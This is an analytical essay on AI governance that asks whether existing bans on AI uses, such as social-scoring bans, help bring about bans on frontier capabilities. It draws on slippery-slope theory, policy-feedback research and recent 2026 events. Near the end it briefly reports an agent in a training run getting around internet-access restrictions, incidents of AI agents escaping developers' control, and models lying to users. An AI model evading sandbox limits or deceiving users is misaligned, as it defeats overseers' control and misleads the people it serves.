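# Whether existing bans on AI uses make later bans on frontier AI capabilities easier

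## What the argument claims, and how banning a use differs from banning a capability

A ban on a use applies to whoever uses the AI. If a law forbids public authorities to score citizens with AI, an authority may still own software that could rank every resident by behaviour, and it breaks the law only by using the software to do so. A ban on a capability applies earlier, to the developer. If a law forbids anyone to train an AI model able to design a pathogen, a developer breaks it by building the model, even if nobody ever asks the model for a pathogen.

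Some bans on AI uses are already law in Europe. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) lists several from the European Union's AI Act, including bans on social scoring and on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools. Bans on capabilities are mostly proposals or guidance. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would prohibit any person or entity in the United States from developing or deploying superintelligence. The term usually means AI that exceeds human ability across most domains, but the bill also covers systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

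Campaigners who want bans on dangerous capabilities often cite existing bans on uses as a foundation for them. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign that began in September 2025, write that they want to "build upon the principles and precedents" already in place. Critics answer that the two kinds of ban have too little in common for one to support the other.

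### Three kinds of ban

In *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) sort bans by what they target. A use ban forbids applying AI for a specified purpose or in a specified setting, regardless of what the system can do. A capability ban forbids building, keeping or releasing a system that can do a specified thing, regardless of how anyone uses it. An outcome ban forbids causing a specified harm with AI, regardless of how the system is designed or what the person responsible intended.

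A legislature worried about "nudification", the use of AI to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude, could write any of these three kinds of law. It could forbid people to make such images with AI. It could forbid companies to release an image model that can make them. Or it could hold liable, without proof of intent, anyone whose AI system causes such an image of a real person to circulate.

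Whether a ban covers a use, an outcome or a capability determines when the state can step in. Authorities can enforce a use ban only after somebody notices the banned conduct. This is a weakness in current law, because 56 percent of the 127 prohibitions that Schwab and colleagues collected do not specify who would detect a breach. An outcome ban applies later still, once there is a victim, and depends on incident reports and liability. A capability ban allows the state to act before anyone misuses a model, because an evaluator can test the model before its release, but somebody must devise the test and set the pass mark.

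Campaigners tend to distinguish uses from behaviours, which does not quite match this scheme. The World Economic Forum (2025) draws this distinction, as does *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's website in support of the Global Call. A behaviour rule requires that a system never do a certain thing, even when a user instructs it to. A model that refuses reliably could satisfy such a rule but still breach a capability ban, because it keeps the underlying ability. The difference matters because refusals can be fragile. Users of early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could disable its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code, as Anderljung and Hazell (2023) note in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. For version 2.0, the developers removed sexual images from the training data, which weakens the ability itself.

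How a developer would show compliance with a rule on behaviour or capability is an open problem. Scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings on the risks of advanced AI, put the burden of proof on developers in their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. They would accept rigorous experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs as evidence. The OECD essay concedes that the makers of today's large language models probably cannot meet such a demand, but argues that regulators should set the standard anyway, as they do for nuclear plants, whose operators must prove a very low probability of failure before starting up. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found researchers divided on red lines for AI systems that do AI research on their own. One, from a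 leading laboratory, thought it would be "a nightmare" to get people to verify compliance. Another said that making a line more concrete weakens its connection to the abstract risk that prompted it.

A ban on training, as opposed to release, is also difficult because there is no model to test until training ends. Legislators therefore use a quantity they can measure in advance, usually the number of arithmetic operations the training run will take. Some laws also use this number to define a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 transparency law for developers, sets the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would pause work on systems above 10²⁵, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, and the head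 of a new federal department would adjust the figure every year. Some such adjustment seems unavoidable, since a fixed threshold would become outdated as the frontier advances. Even with adjustment, the number of operations is only a rough proxy for capability.

### Why a limit on capabilities is the blunter tool

Anderljung and Hazell gave an early account of what a government gains and loses by restricting capabilities. They describe misuse as a chain of events. Someone acquires the means, such as AI and laboratory materials, and misuses them, the misuse reaches its victims, and society responds. Governments can intervene at any of these points by keeping the means out of reach, limiting the damage, or punishing the offender.

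Restrictions on capabilities act at the start of the chain of events leading to harm, and Anderljung and Hazell call them blunt for that reason. The further a measure is from the harm, the less those who impose it know about what the user will do. A question about how to break into a computer network may come from a criminal or from the staff who defend it, and the developer of a language model often cannot tell which. A court dealing with a break-in afterwards has the facts of the case.

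They express the trade-off as a product of two ratios:

Misuse-Use Tradeoff = Value Ratio × Targetedness Ratio

The Value Ratio is the number of misuses divided by the number of legitimate uses, times the average harm of a misuse divided by the average benefit of a legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the share of misuses that a measure catches divided by the share of legitimate uses it catches, times its average effect on a misuse divided by its average effect on a legitimate use. The two ratios multiplied together equal the harm that the measure prevents divided by the benefit it destroys, so a measure does more good than harm when the product exceeds 1.

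A complete and effective ban on a model stops every misuse and every legitimate use, so its Targetedness Ratio is 1 and the formula's result depends only on the Value Ratio. To use invented figures, if one use in a hundred is a misuse, and a misuse does ten times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the Value Ratio is 0.1 and the ban destroys ten times the value it saves. If one use in ten thousand is a misuse but each does a hundred thousand times as much harm as an ordinary use does good, the ratio is 10 and the ban saves ten times the value it destroys. A ban on a use leaves most legitimate activity alone, so it can score well even in the first case, and even if the police catch few offenders.

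The product does not measure how much harm remains. A use ban that stops a tenth of all misuses with almost no downside gets an excellent score, even though nine tenths of the harm still happens. A society might live with that for fake images, but not for engineered pandemics, where punishment afterwards would do little for the victims. Anderljung and Hazell reach roughly the same conclusion. They hold that restrictions on capabilities are warranted when measures later in the chain do not suffice, the potential harm is great, and the capability can be restricted without much damage to legitimate uses. Their example of the first condition is nuclear weapons, which states try to keep others from acquiring because defence against them is hard and deterrence is dangerous.

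One of their cases resembles the pathogen law. In 2021 two researchers took MegaSyn, a machine-learning program for drug discovery that normally penalises toxicity, and set it to reward toxicity instead. Within a few hours, running on a 2015 MacBook, it had listed over 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell suggest that developers offer such programs only through an online interface, with a filter on toxic outputs, an approval process for researchers who need those outputs, and a log of who asked for what. They think controls on chemical synthesis probably matter more. They do not propose banning the programs. Since they use "restricting capabilities" to cover much more than bans, their paper supports capability bans less than its title might suggest. The case also shows that a ban on frontier models can miss a dangerous capability,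 because a program that runs on an old laptop falls far below any threshold of 10²⁵ operations.

### The precedent argument in steps

A red line is a limit on AI uses or behaviours that is meant to hold under all circumstances. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea partly to arms control, where the treaties on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel mines rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition, not just management. Some limits that campaigners count as red lines are less strict. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", which makes these limits conditional.

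A political precedent is an earlier decision that makes a later one more or less likely without binding anyone. A court precedent may oblige a judge to decide the same way, but a parliament that has banned social scoring can still reject any other AI ban. The first ban can therefore affect later decisions only through persuasion, habit or institutions.

Randolph and Rotenberg made an early version of the argument in 2024. They called the protection of fundamental rights "a good starting point for AI prohibitions", cited the bans on social scoring, and urged American lawmakers to look at proposals to prohibit unsafe AI systems. They also drew on consumer law, including the 1988 American ban on lawn darts. That ban took a product off the market regardless of how buyers meant to use it, so in this respect it resembles a capability ban more closely than the social-scoring bans do.

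Laid out in steps, the argument runs like this:

1. Governments have enacted bans on some uses of AI.
2. They have thereby shown that a legislature can agree to put some AI off limits, write the limit into law and enforce it.
3. Bans on frontier capabilities pose similar enough problems that success with uses is a sign that they too can succeed.
4. An enacted ban also leaves something behind, such as a legal category, an agency or a coalition, which makes the next ban easier to pass.
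5. What a use ban leaves behind is of use to people who want a capability ban.
6. Existing use bans therefore make bans on frontier capabilities both more credible and easier to obtain.

The conclusion combines two claims, either of which can be true without the other. The evidence claim is that enacted bans are evidence that prohibiting AI is feasible. The causal claim is that enacted bans make later ones easier.

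Suppose public alarm about AI leads a parliament to ban social scoring and, five years later, a frontier capability. The scoring ban was good evidence that the capability ban was coming, but it did not help cause it. Alarm drove both decisions, so repealing the first ban in the meantime would not have affected the second. Now suppose a city bans police facial recognition and the police evade the ban at will. That ban is poor evidence that prohibition works, but the organisations and legislators who fought for it may have learned how to write and pass a technology ban, and may turn to frontier models next.

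The two claims also need different tests. To test the causal claim, one has to compare the later decisions of places that adopted an early ban with those of similar places that did not. The evidence claim depends mainly on how unlikely use bans would be if capability bans could not pass. If legislatures would pass use bans anyway, because such bans are popular and take little effort to pass, then their existence is almost no evidence about whether a capability ban could pass.

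Critics of the argument say that use bans require little sacrifice, bind few powerful actors and do not restrict development. Much in the survey by Schwab and colleagues supports them. It covers jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, while most of the leading models come from the United States and China. The prohibitions it records target uses nearly four times as often as capabilities, and none sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect. Schwab and colleagues conclude that national practice "largely" could not provide the basis for an international agreement on red lines. Their sample excludes American and Chinese law, and defence in every jurisdiction, so it cannot show what the United States and China might accept. The EU AI Act also exempts systems made exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes.

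The Sanders–Casar bill gives some idea of how much more demanding a capability ban is than a use ban. Its penalties include dissolution for companies (which its sponsors call the "corporate death penalty") and up to 20 years in prison for individuals, and it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). But the critics' points apply more to the evidence claim than to the causal claim, because a use ban that was easy to pass may still create an agency or a legal category that later legislators can use.

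*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, shows how little the two kinds of ban overlap. It would restrict research that significantly advances general-purpose AI toward superintelligence, but allow research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, that does not have this effect. A government could obey every ban on social scoring while doing the research the treaty restricts, or comply with the treaty and still score its citizens with software it already has.

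## How one ban can make the next one easier or harder

One ban can affect another even when the two have almost no content in common. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), by the American law professor Eugene Volokh, gives the fullest account of how this happens. Volokh uses "slippery slope" for any case in which one decision materially raises the chance that other people will later make a second decision that the person weighing the first one opposes. He writes for readers who fear the second decision, but people who want it can use the same mechanisms.

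On his account, the important question is whether later voters, judges and legislators will draw a sensible line between the two decisions, and it matters little whether anyone could. To refute the causal claim, critics who show that use bans and capability bans differ in kind would therefore also have to show that none of the routes from one to the other works.

### Lower costs

In one of Volokh's examples, a city is considering street cameras. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras without face recognition, and three fifths want cameras with it. But 30 percent of each pro-camera group would vote no because of the expense. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42 percent and fails, while a proposal for plain cameras gets 56 percent and passes. Once the city has paid for the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, so expense is no longer a reason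 to vote no. Face recognition then passes with 60 percent, although nobody has changed their mind about surveillance.

A first measure can also leave the government with information, experience or legal powers that make a later one easier to carry out. With a gun register, the police know where the guns are, and if guns are later banned, the register may give them grounds for a search warrant. Volokh lists six ways in which registration might lead to confiscation, and the only two he finds fairly plausible are of this kind.

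A use ban lowers the cost of a capability ban only if the state can use the same powers, staff or records to enforce both. Inspectors who enforce a ban on emotion recognition at work need access to employers and their software contracts. A capability ban needs people who can test a model before its release, and records of how much computing went into training it. A power to demand documents from developers would help enforce a capability ban, but a complaints line for employees would not. Volokh points out that a city could deliberately make a later move to face recognition harder by buying cameras that do not work with it. Many use bans may unintentionally do something similar by setting up enforcement systems that cannot be used for a capability ban.

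A failed first step can also make the next one harder. Volokh expects voters to become more sceptical of a large school-voucher programme if a small one fails outright. But he also observes that when people widely flout a ban, voters often want tougher enforcement rather than repeal. After California's first ban on assault weapons proved ineffective, the state passed a broader one, which supporters presented as closing a loophole. This may be the most direct path from banning AI uses to banning capabilities. If people keep making fake nudes after a legislature has forbidden it, the legislature has a reason to restrict the image models.

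Rules that are hard to apply are unstable for a similar reason. *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, an instalment of the article on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, gives the example of obscenity, which is an exception to free speech protection in American law. The Supreme Court came within one vote of abolishing the exception, partly because the test for obscenity seemed so hard to apply. The simpler rule in that case would have been no ban, so campaigners for bans cannot count on a complex rule being replaced by a stricter one.

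### Changed attitudes

People who lack the time to study a question often take the law as a guide to what is right. Volokh cites a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 percent when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. He expects the effect to be largest when the subject is complicated, few people hold firm views and the public trusts the legislature. AI probably meets the first two conditions in most countries.

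A ban's effect on later bans depends on what people think justified it. The same is true of other laws. If a city installs cameras to photograph drivers who run red lights, some people will conclude that the police may photograph lawbreakers, and others that the police may film anyone in public. Only the broader reading helps a later proposal for cameras on every street. Similarly, if people understand a ban on social scoring to mean that governments must not rank their citizens, it supports further protections of individual rights. It supports a ban on frontier capabilities only if they understand it to mean that some AI is too dangerous to permit. Volokh warns that nobody can be sure in advance which reading people will adopt, since they forget the debate while the law remains in force.

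### Small steps, power and momentum

Volokh asks his readers how they would react to a proposed ban on .50-calibre rifles, which hardly anyone owns. Most people would not care much. Journalists give small changes little coverage, voters defer to institutions they generally trust, and anyone who objects loudly looks like an extremist. A series of such changes can add up to something that voters would have rejected if they had seen it all at once.

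This tolerance is unlikely to lead a legislature that has banned social scoring to pass the Sanders–Casar bill, because that is obviously a large change. It could matter more once a limit on capabilities exists. Lowering a threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations looks like a technical adjustment, even though it extends the limit to models trained with a tenth as much computing.

A law can also change who has political power. Volokh imagines an electorate in which half the voters own guns. Owners oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, and the other half favour it by 75 to 25, so the ban loses with 47.5 percent. The legislature then makes new guns harder to buy, and ownership gradually falls to 40 percent. The ban now wins with 53 percent, even though opinion within each group hasn't changed.

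Some advocates pursue such effects deliberately. Hertel-Fernandez's *Policy Feedback as Political Weapon* describes a conservative network that promoted laws against public-sector unions in one American state after another to weaken a political rival. Bans on AI uses don't weaken frontier developers in this way, since developers lose neither money nor staff when a town hall is forbidden to score its residents. If anything, developers gain strength over time, because a use ban leaves the building of frontier models lawful and the companies that would fight a capability ban can keep growing. Volokh suggests a similar effect with marijuana, where legalising the drug but banning advertisements for it would create an industry with the money and employees to lobby against the advertising ban.

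Such effects belong to what political scientists call policy feedback, in which laws create agencies, experts and interest groups that later defend or extend them. *When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson 1993) identifies two main mechanisms: policies give political actors resources and incentives, and they supply information and cues that encourage people to interpret politics in particular ways. California's prison guards are an example of the first. Volokh recounts that in October 1994 they gave $425,000 to Governor Pete Wilson, whose support for longer sentences meant jobs for thousands more guards.

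An AI agency might likewise press for a wider remit, but only if the ban creates an agency. Many of the prohibitions surveyed by Schwab and colleagues don't make anyone responsible for detecting breaches, so there are no enforcement staff who could lobby for the next ban. There is also reason to discount the theory somewhat. Pierson complained that research on feedback was mostly anecdotal. Patashnik adds in *Backlash Politics in America's Disunited and Polarized State* that scholars developed the theory when American politics was far less polarised, which led them to stress how new policies become entrenched.

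Momentum works through the strength that legislators believe a movement has. They do not know how many votes a position will cost them, so they treat the movement's latest win or loss as information. In May 1991, after the House of Representatives had passed the Brady Bill, a modest gun-control measure, Representative Charles Schumer declared that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. That October the House voted 247 to 177 against adding a ban on 13 models of assault weapon to a crime bill. (Between countries, a similar process can become a norm cascade, in which states adopt a rule quickly because many others have.)

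Legislators can judge a movement's strength from a win only if it beat a strong opponent. Campaigners who pass a use ban that no frontier developer opposed have shown little about whether they could beat one. Winning can also weaken a movement. After the United States adopted Prohibition, donations to anti-alcohol groups fell sharply, in part because prominent supporters thought they had already won.

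### How a first ban can get in the way

A weak measure may reduce support for a strong one. Six survey experiments on climate policy, published in 2019, tested this. In the first, 201 people imagined themselves as policymakers and read about a carbon tax of $40 a ton and a "nudge" that would enrol households in a renewable-energy plan unless they opted out. When participants could only accept or reject the tax, 70 percent accepted it. When they could choose the tax, the nudge, both or neither, only 55 percent chose an option that included the tax.

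An experiment with 802 participants tested whether people simply dislike passing two measures at once. Support for the tax was 45 percent when participants could choose only the tax, 44 percent when they could combine it with a nudge toward retirement saving, and 26 percent when they were offered the green-energy nudge. The order of the questions also mattered. In another experiment, 61 percent backed the tax when asked about it first, but only 43 percent did after deciding on the nudge. Deciding on the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge. Support for the tax showed a similar drop, from 76 to 59 percent, among alumni of a public policy school, more than half of whom had worked in roles that influenced policy. A replication of the first experiment had weaker results, with falls of about eight points that were not statistically significant.

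The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the nudge would do. With that information, 72 percent supported the tax, compared with 60 percent without it, and support for the nudge hardly changed.

The choices were hypothetical and made within minutes, and a nudge is not a ban, so the size of the effect may not carry over to AI. If the pattern does, campaigners would do better to describe a use ban as a small measure that leaves the larger danger untouched than to celebrate it as a breakthrough. The result for retirement saving also complicates the arguments on both sides of the debate. A use ban should relieve pressure for a capability ban only if people think the two address the same problem, and much the same condition applies to the helpful effect on attitudes. If the public sees the two as unrelated, as the critics do, a use ban will probably neither raise nor lower public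 support for a capability ban by much.

A first ban may also provoke organised opposition. Patashnik (2023), in *Countermobilization*, argues that this happens when policies impose losses, overreach or threaten arrangements that people value. A ban on a practice that few companies depend on is unlikely to do any of these things, but a premature ban on a frontier capability could do all three and so make the next ban harder to pass.

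People who fear a second ban may fight the first one. Volokh thinks it can be rational to resist a harmless proposal because its sponsors want something more drastic later. He quotes Pete Shields, the founder of an American gun-control group, who said in 1976 that registration was a step toward outlawing nearly all private possession of handguns. After reading that, a gun owner who had no objection to registration could reasonably vote against it. Campaigners who present bans on social scoring as a foundation for bans on frontier models similarly give AI developers a reason to fight the social-scoring bans. Volokh suggests calming such fears with a constitutional right that rules out the drastic step, but this would not help campaigners who want that step. His other suggestion, a package in which each side wins something, might suit them better, although they would give up the momentum of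 a clear victory.

The third danger is that the first law sets the wrong template. *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (Pierson, 2000) explains path dependence by increasing returns, meaning that each step along a path makes it more attractive to continue than to switch. Where the first AI bans prohibit purposes, officials learn to ask what a system is for, company lawyers write their advice around purposes, and courts build up rulings about them. Adding another forbidden purpose then takes little work, while a capability ban still needs its own definitions, tests and staff. A use ban can therefore make the next use ban easier and a capability ban less attractive by comparison.

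A legislature can avoid following the model of an earlier law by writing a separate one, as California did for frontier models. This is harder where a weak national law overrides stronger local ones, as can happen in the United States through federal pre-emption.

### How much an existing ban proves

The evidence claim does not depend on any of these routes. Bayes' rule shows how far existing use bans should raise an estimate that capability bans are feasible. Let F mean that a legislature could pass and enforce a capability ban, and U that legislatures have banned some uses. Then

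P(F | U) = P(U | F) × P(F) / [P(U | F) × P(F) + P(U | not F) × P(not F)]

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 percent chance that capability bans are feasible. She would expect to see use bans with 95 percent probability if they are, and with 80 percent probability if they are not, because use bans are popular and easy to adopt. Seeing use bans therefore raises her estimate from 10 percent to about 11.7 percent (0.095 / (0.095 + 0.72)). Even if use bans were certain wherever capability bans are feasible, her estimate would reach only about 12.2 percent, because use bans would still be 80 percent likely where capability bans are not feasible.

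If she would expect the ban with 50 percent probability when capability bans are feasible and 10 percent when they are not, the calculation becomes 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.09), or about 36 percent. So a ban is informative only if it would have been unlikely if capability bans were infeasible. A ban that everybody welcomed does not meet that condition, but one that a legislature passed over the resistance of a company with a lot to lose might.

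Campaigners could reply that there are many use bans and that small updates add up, but they add up to less when the bans aren't independent. Ten bans of the kind that is easy to pass would raise the estimate from 10 percent to about 38 percent if each were independent of the others. Legislatures, however, copy one another and respond to the same scandals. If nine of the ten bans merely copied the first, those nine would add almost nothing to the estimate.

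### What would show that one ban caused another

Volokh had hoped to include case studies in his article but decided against it because it is generally very hard to tell whether a later law would have passed without the earlier one. He describes an example from Princeton, New Jersey, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Slippery Slope Arguments*. In 1993 the vice chairwoman of the local health commission said its concern was minors' access to cigarette machines, and denied that there was any slippery slope toward a total ban on smoking in public places. The commission later banned smoking in all public places of accommodation, including restaurants and taverns. The action on cigarette machines may have led to the broader ban, or growing hostility to smoking may have led to both.

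Shared sponsors are ambiguous evidence that one ban led to another, because advocates who wanted both from the outset might have won the second without the first. The network that Hertel-Fernandez describes likewise had its own reasons to move on to the next state. Stronger evidence would be legislators who had no position on frontier models before they worked on a use ban, and who then took up a capability ban with the allies and knowledge they had gained.

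Reused text is easier to check. If a capability bill copies its definitions or penalties from a use ban, its drafters plainly used the earlier law, though copying may have saved them only a few weeks' work. The evidence of influence is stronger when decision-makers cite the earlier law as a reason for their decision. In *Baker v. State* (1999), the Vermont Supreme Court held that the state must give same-sex couples all or most of the legal rights of married couples, relying partly on the legislature's earlier decisions to allow gay adoption and prohibit discrimination. Volokh concedes that the court might have reached the same result without those laws, although the judges evidently expected the argument to persuade.

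Reused institutions are better evidence, at least for the cost route. In 1997 officials in Canberra counted 174 registered firearms that had become illegal and were still unaccounted for, and the firearms registry began tracking them down. Without the register, nobody would have known which guns to look for. The AI equivalent would be a government office created to enforce a use ban that later tested frontier models with the same staff and powers. It would still be unclear whether, without that office, the government would have built a new one at modest expense.

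Timing can help show whether a use ban led to a later capability ban or whether something else, such as public alarm, caused both. If use bans help, places that have one should restrict capabilities sooner than equally alarmed places that do not. The gap should appear only after the ban has had time to have the proposed effect, for example once a new agency has hired its staff. The fairest comparison would be between legislatures that narrowly passed a use ban and legislatures that narrowly rejected one, because a few votes decided which of them had a ban.

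## What campaigners cite when they call for new AI bans

Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, run the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. They want governments to agree on international red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 90 organisations and 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers.

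Some signatories work for companies the red lines would bind. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, signed as individuals, and the Chinese developer Z.ai signed as an organisation. Signing commits them to little so far, because the organisers do not endorse any specific red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

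Several legislators also signed, including Brando Benifei and Sergey Lagodinsky, who helped steer the EU AI Act through the European Parliament, and Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety legislation. Politicians who moved from use bans to capability limits would be good evidence that one led to the other. But the AI Act also regulates general-purpose models, so Benifei and Lagodinsky worked on both those rules and the use bans, and their signatures do not show which part of that work mattered.

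### What the campaign counts as a precedent

In their FAQ, the organisers answer no to the question "Are we starting from scratch?" The table sorts the precedents they cite. A "capability commitment" here is a promise by a developer or government to hold back a system because of what it can do.

| Precedent | Kind | What it can support | What it cannot support |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on AI ethics (2021) | Use ban, as a recommendation | 193 states can agree in words to rule out social scoring and mass surveillance | That they will enforce this, or limit models |
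| EU AI Act's "unacceptable risk" tier | Use ban, binding | A large legislature can write AI prohibitions into law | That it would ban a model for its abilities |
| US–China understanding on nuclear weapons (2024) | Use ban, as a political statement | Rival powers can accept the same limit | That either would restrict its developers |
| Seoul commitments (2024) | Capability commitment, voluntary | Developers accept that some risks would be intolerable | That they would stop, since safeguards can lift the limit |
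| Companies' safety frameworks | Capability commitment, voluntary | Developers can define dangerous capability levels | That the limits survive competition |
| IDAIS Beijing statement (2024) | Neither: experts' proposal | Leading scientists can agree on capabilities to restrict | That governments or developers agree with them |
| Universal Guidelines for AI (2018) | Neither: experts' proposal | The demand to shut down uncontrollable systems is several years old | That anyone with the power to do so has accepted it |
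| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | Neither: general duties | States can conclude a binding treaty on AI | That they can agree on a specific prohibition |
| America's AI Action Plan | Neither: evaluation programme | The US government wants better ways to test models | That it would ban a model that fails a test |

The governments on this list have ruled out only uses of AI. The limits on capabilities come from experts, who have no power to enact them, or from companies that can change them later. The Beijing statement, for example, calls for restrictions on AI systems that can copy or develop themselves without human oversight. That would be a capability ban if a state adopted it. The organisers include a similar rule among their examples of possible red lines, but they support it by citing a consensus among Chinese and American scientists, whereas they can cite governments for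 two of their examples on uses.

The nuclear understanding is the most impressive of the use bans because it limits the armed forces of the two countries where most leading models are made. But neither government had an obvious reason to want a machine to decide on a nuclear launch. Both would probably have agreed to keep humans in control even if they never intended to limit frontier models, so the agreement is only weak evidence that a capability ban is likely.

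If the American evaluation programme trains people to test models, it could do more to make a capability ban workable than several of the bans on the list. The programme itself prohibits nothing, and its organisers claim only that governments could later base thresholds on it.

The use bans that governments have found easiest to adopt also mostly address different dangers from the ones campaigners now cite. Over six months, the campaigners held six workshops in five countries, and they report that the same six dangers came up each time: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation, and harm to children. This list overlaps with those bans on child safety and perhaps manipulation, but it does not include social scoring.

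The organisers argue that red lines are feasible because they are the minimum on which states can agree. This is plausible, but if states have so far agreed only on the minimum, their agreement is poor evidence that they would accept more burdensome limits. The organisers cite treaties outside AI, including those on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, as proof that governments can accept burdensome limits.

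### What happened to the companies' thresholds

The campaign's organisers write in their FAQ that companies have started to put red lines on AI behaviour into practice. They quote OpenAI's rule for models above a critical level of hacking ability, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. These capability commitments have been tested since the campaign began.

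On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its upcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, would reach the critical level of cybersecurity risk, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). It also kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) on hold until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). On 1 September OpenAI declared Astra its first model at the critical level, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers. Only a small group of testers was to have the full hacking capabilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

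OpenAI did not necessarily break its promise, because the rule requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges when it has. The threshold led to some delay and then to restrictions on access. A capability ban would have forbidden OpenAI to release or even keep the model.

The episode is a precedent that supports part of the campaigners' case. A developer described a dangerous level of ability in advance, assessed its own model against that description and announced that the model had reached it. Anyone who drafts a capability ban also has to define such a level. But the episode is not evidence that a developer will give up a valuable model because it has reached that level.

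Later that month, after an agent in a training run got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI did pause other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other work in which they use tools, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). So a developer will sometimes halt work at the frontier, but OpenAI did so in response to an incident and remained free to decide when to resume.

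In 2023 Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if its safeguards fell behind. Under a new version of its policy that took effect in February 2026, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The promise now lapses when rivals are close, which is also when a pause would hurt the company most. A version of the campaign's FAQ written after the change, since it cites a report from March 2026, still gives Anthropic's policy as an example of red lines in practice.

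Around the same time, Anthropic refused to drop limits on two uses of its models, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* also cites this refusal. The company kept its restrictions on use under pressure from a powerful customer, but loosened a restriction on development. One company's behaviour doesn't prove a rule, but this case fits the critics' view that limits on uses are easier to keep. A plausible reason is that losing a contract costs a known sum, while falling behind at the frontier could endanger the whole business.

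Weak company promises can still help campaigners, because they give legislators something to enforce. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, recalls pledges by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta and presents the bill as a way to hold the companies to their word. It also claims that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour the pledges, which is too strong given OpenAI's pauses in August, but the sponsors plainly regard the pledges as a useful argument. California moved from an ineffective ban on assault weapons to a broader one in a similar way, although the weak first measure in this case was a company promise about capabilities rather than a law.

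### Proposals to ban superintelligence outright

The sponsors of the Sanders–Casar bill make little use of the precedents in the FAQ apart from those company pledges. Their announcement and summary of the bill do not mention social scoring, facial recognition or any other banned use of AI. The sponsors rely mainly on recent incidents in which AI agents escaped their developers' control, and on comparisons with other regulated dangers. In the summary, for example, they compare the bill's maximum prison sentence of 20 years to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

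Nuclear law is a closer model for a capability ban than a law on social scoring is, because it punishes people for making a weapon even if they never use it. The comparison is weaker on definitions, since a ban on superintelligence has to describe something nobody has built yet. Police and prosecutors already know what a nuclear weapon is, and making one takes rare materials.

The sponsors have tried to solve this by also banning systems that show warning signs of superintelligence. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would prohibit systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. The scope of the ban depends on how these characteristics are defined. Current models already lie to their users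 sometimes, so a loose definition of deception could cover products that companies sell today.

The Los Angeles Times reported that some employees of AI companies back the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Others who worry about superintelligence are more cautious. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the problem seriously but called for a more measured approach. The bill had no number when Sanders and Casar unveiled it on 23 September 2026. If Congress does not pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027, they will have to reintroduce it.

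In September 2026 the British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the campaign group ControlAI had drafted. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill covers AI that could seriously damage national security because it can displace, evade or disable the human authorities responsible. Because this definition makes no comparison with human intelligence, the ban could cover a system with narrow skills that let it defeat the authorities, but not a highly intelligent system unable to do so.

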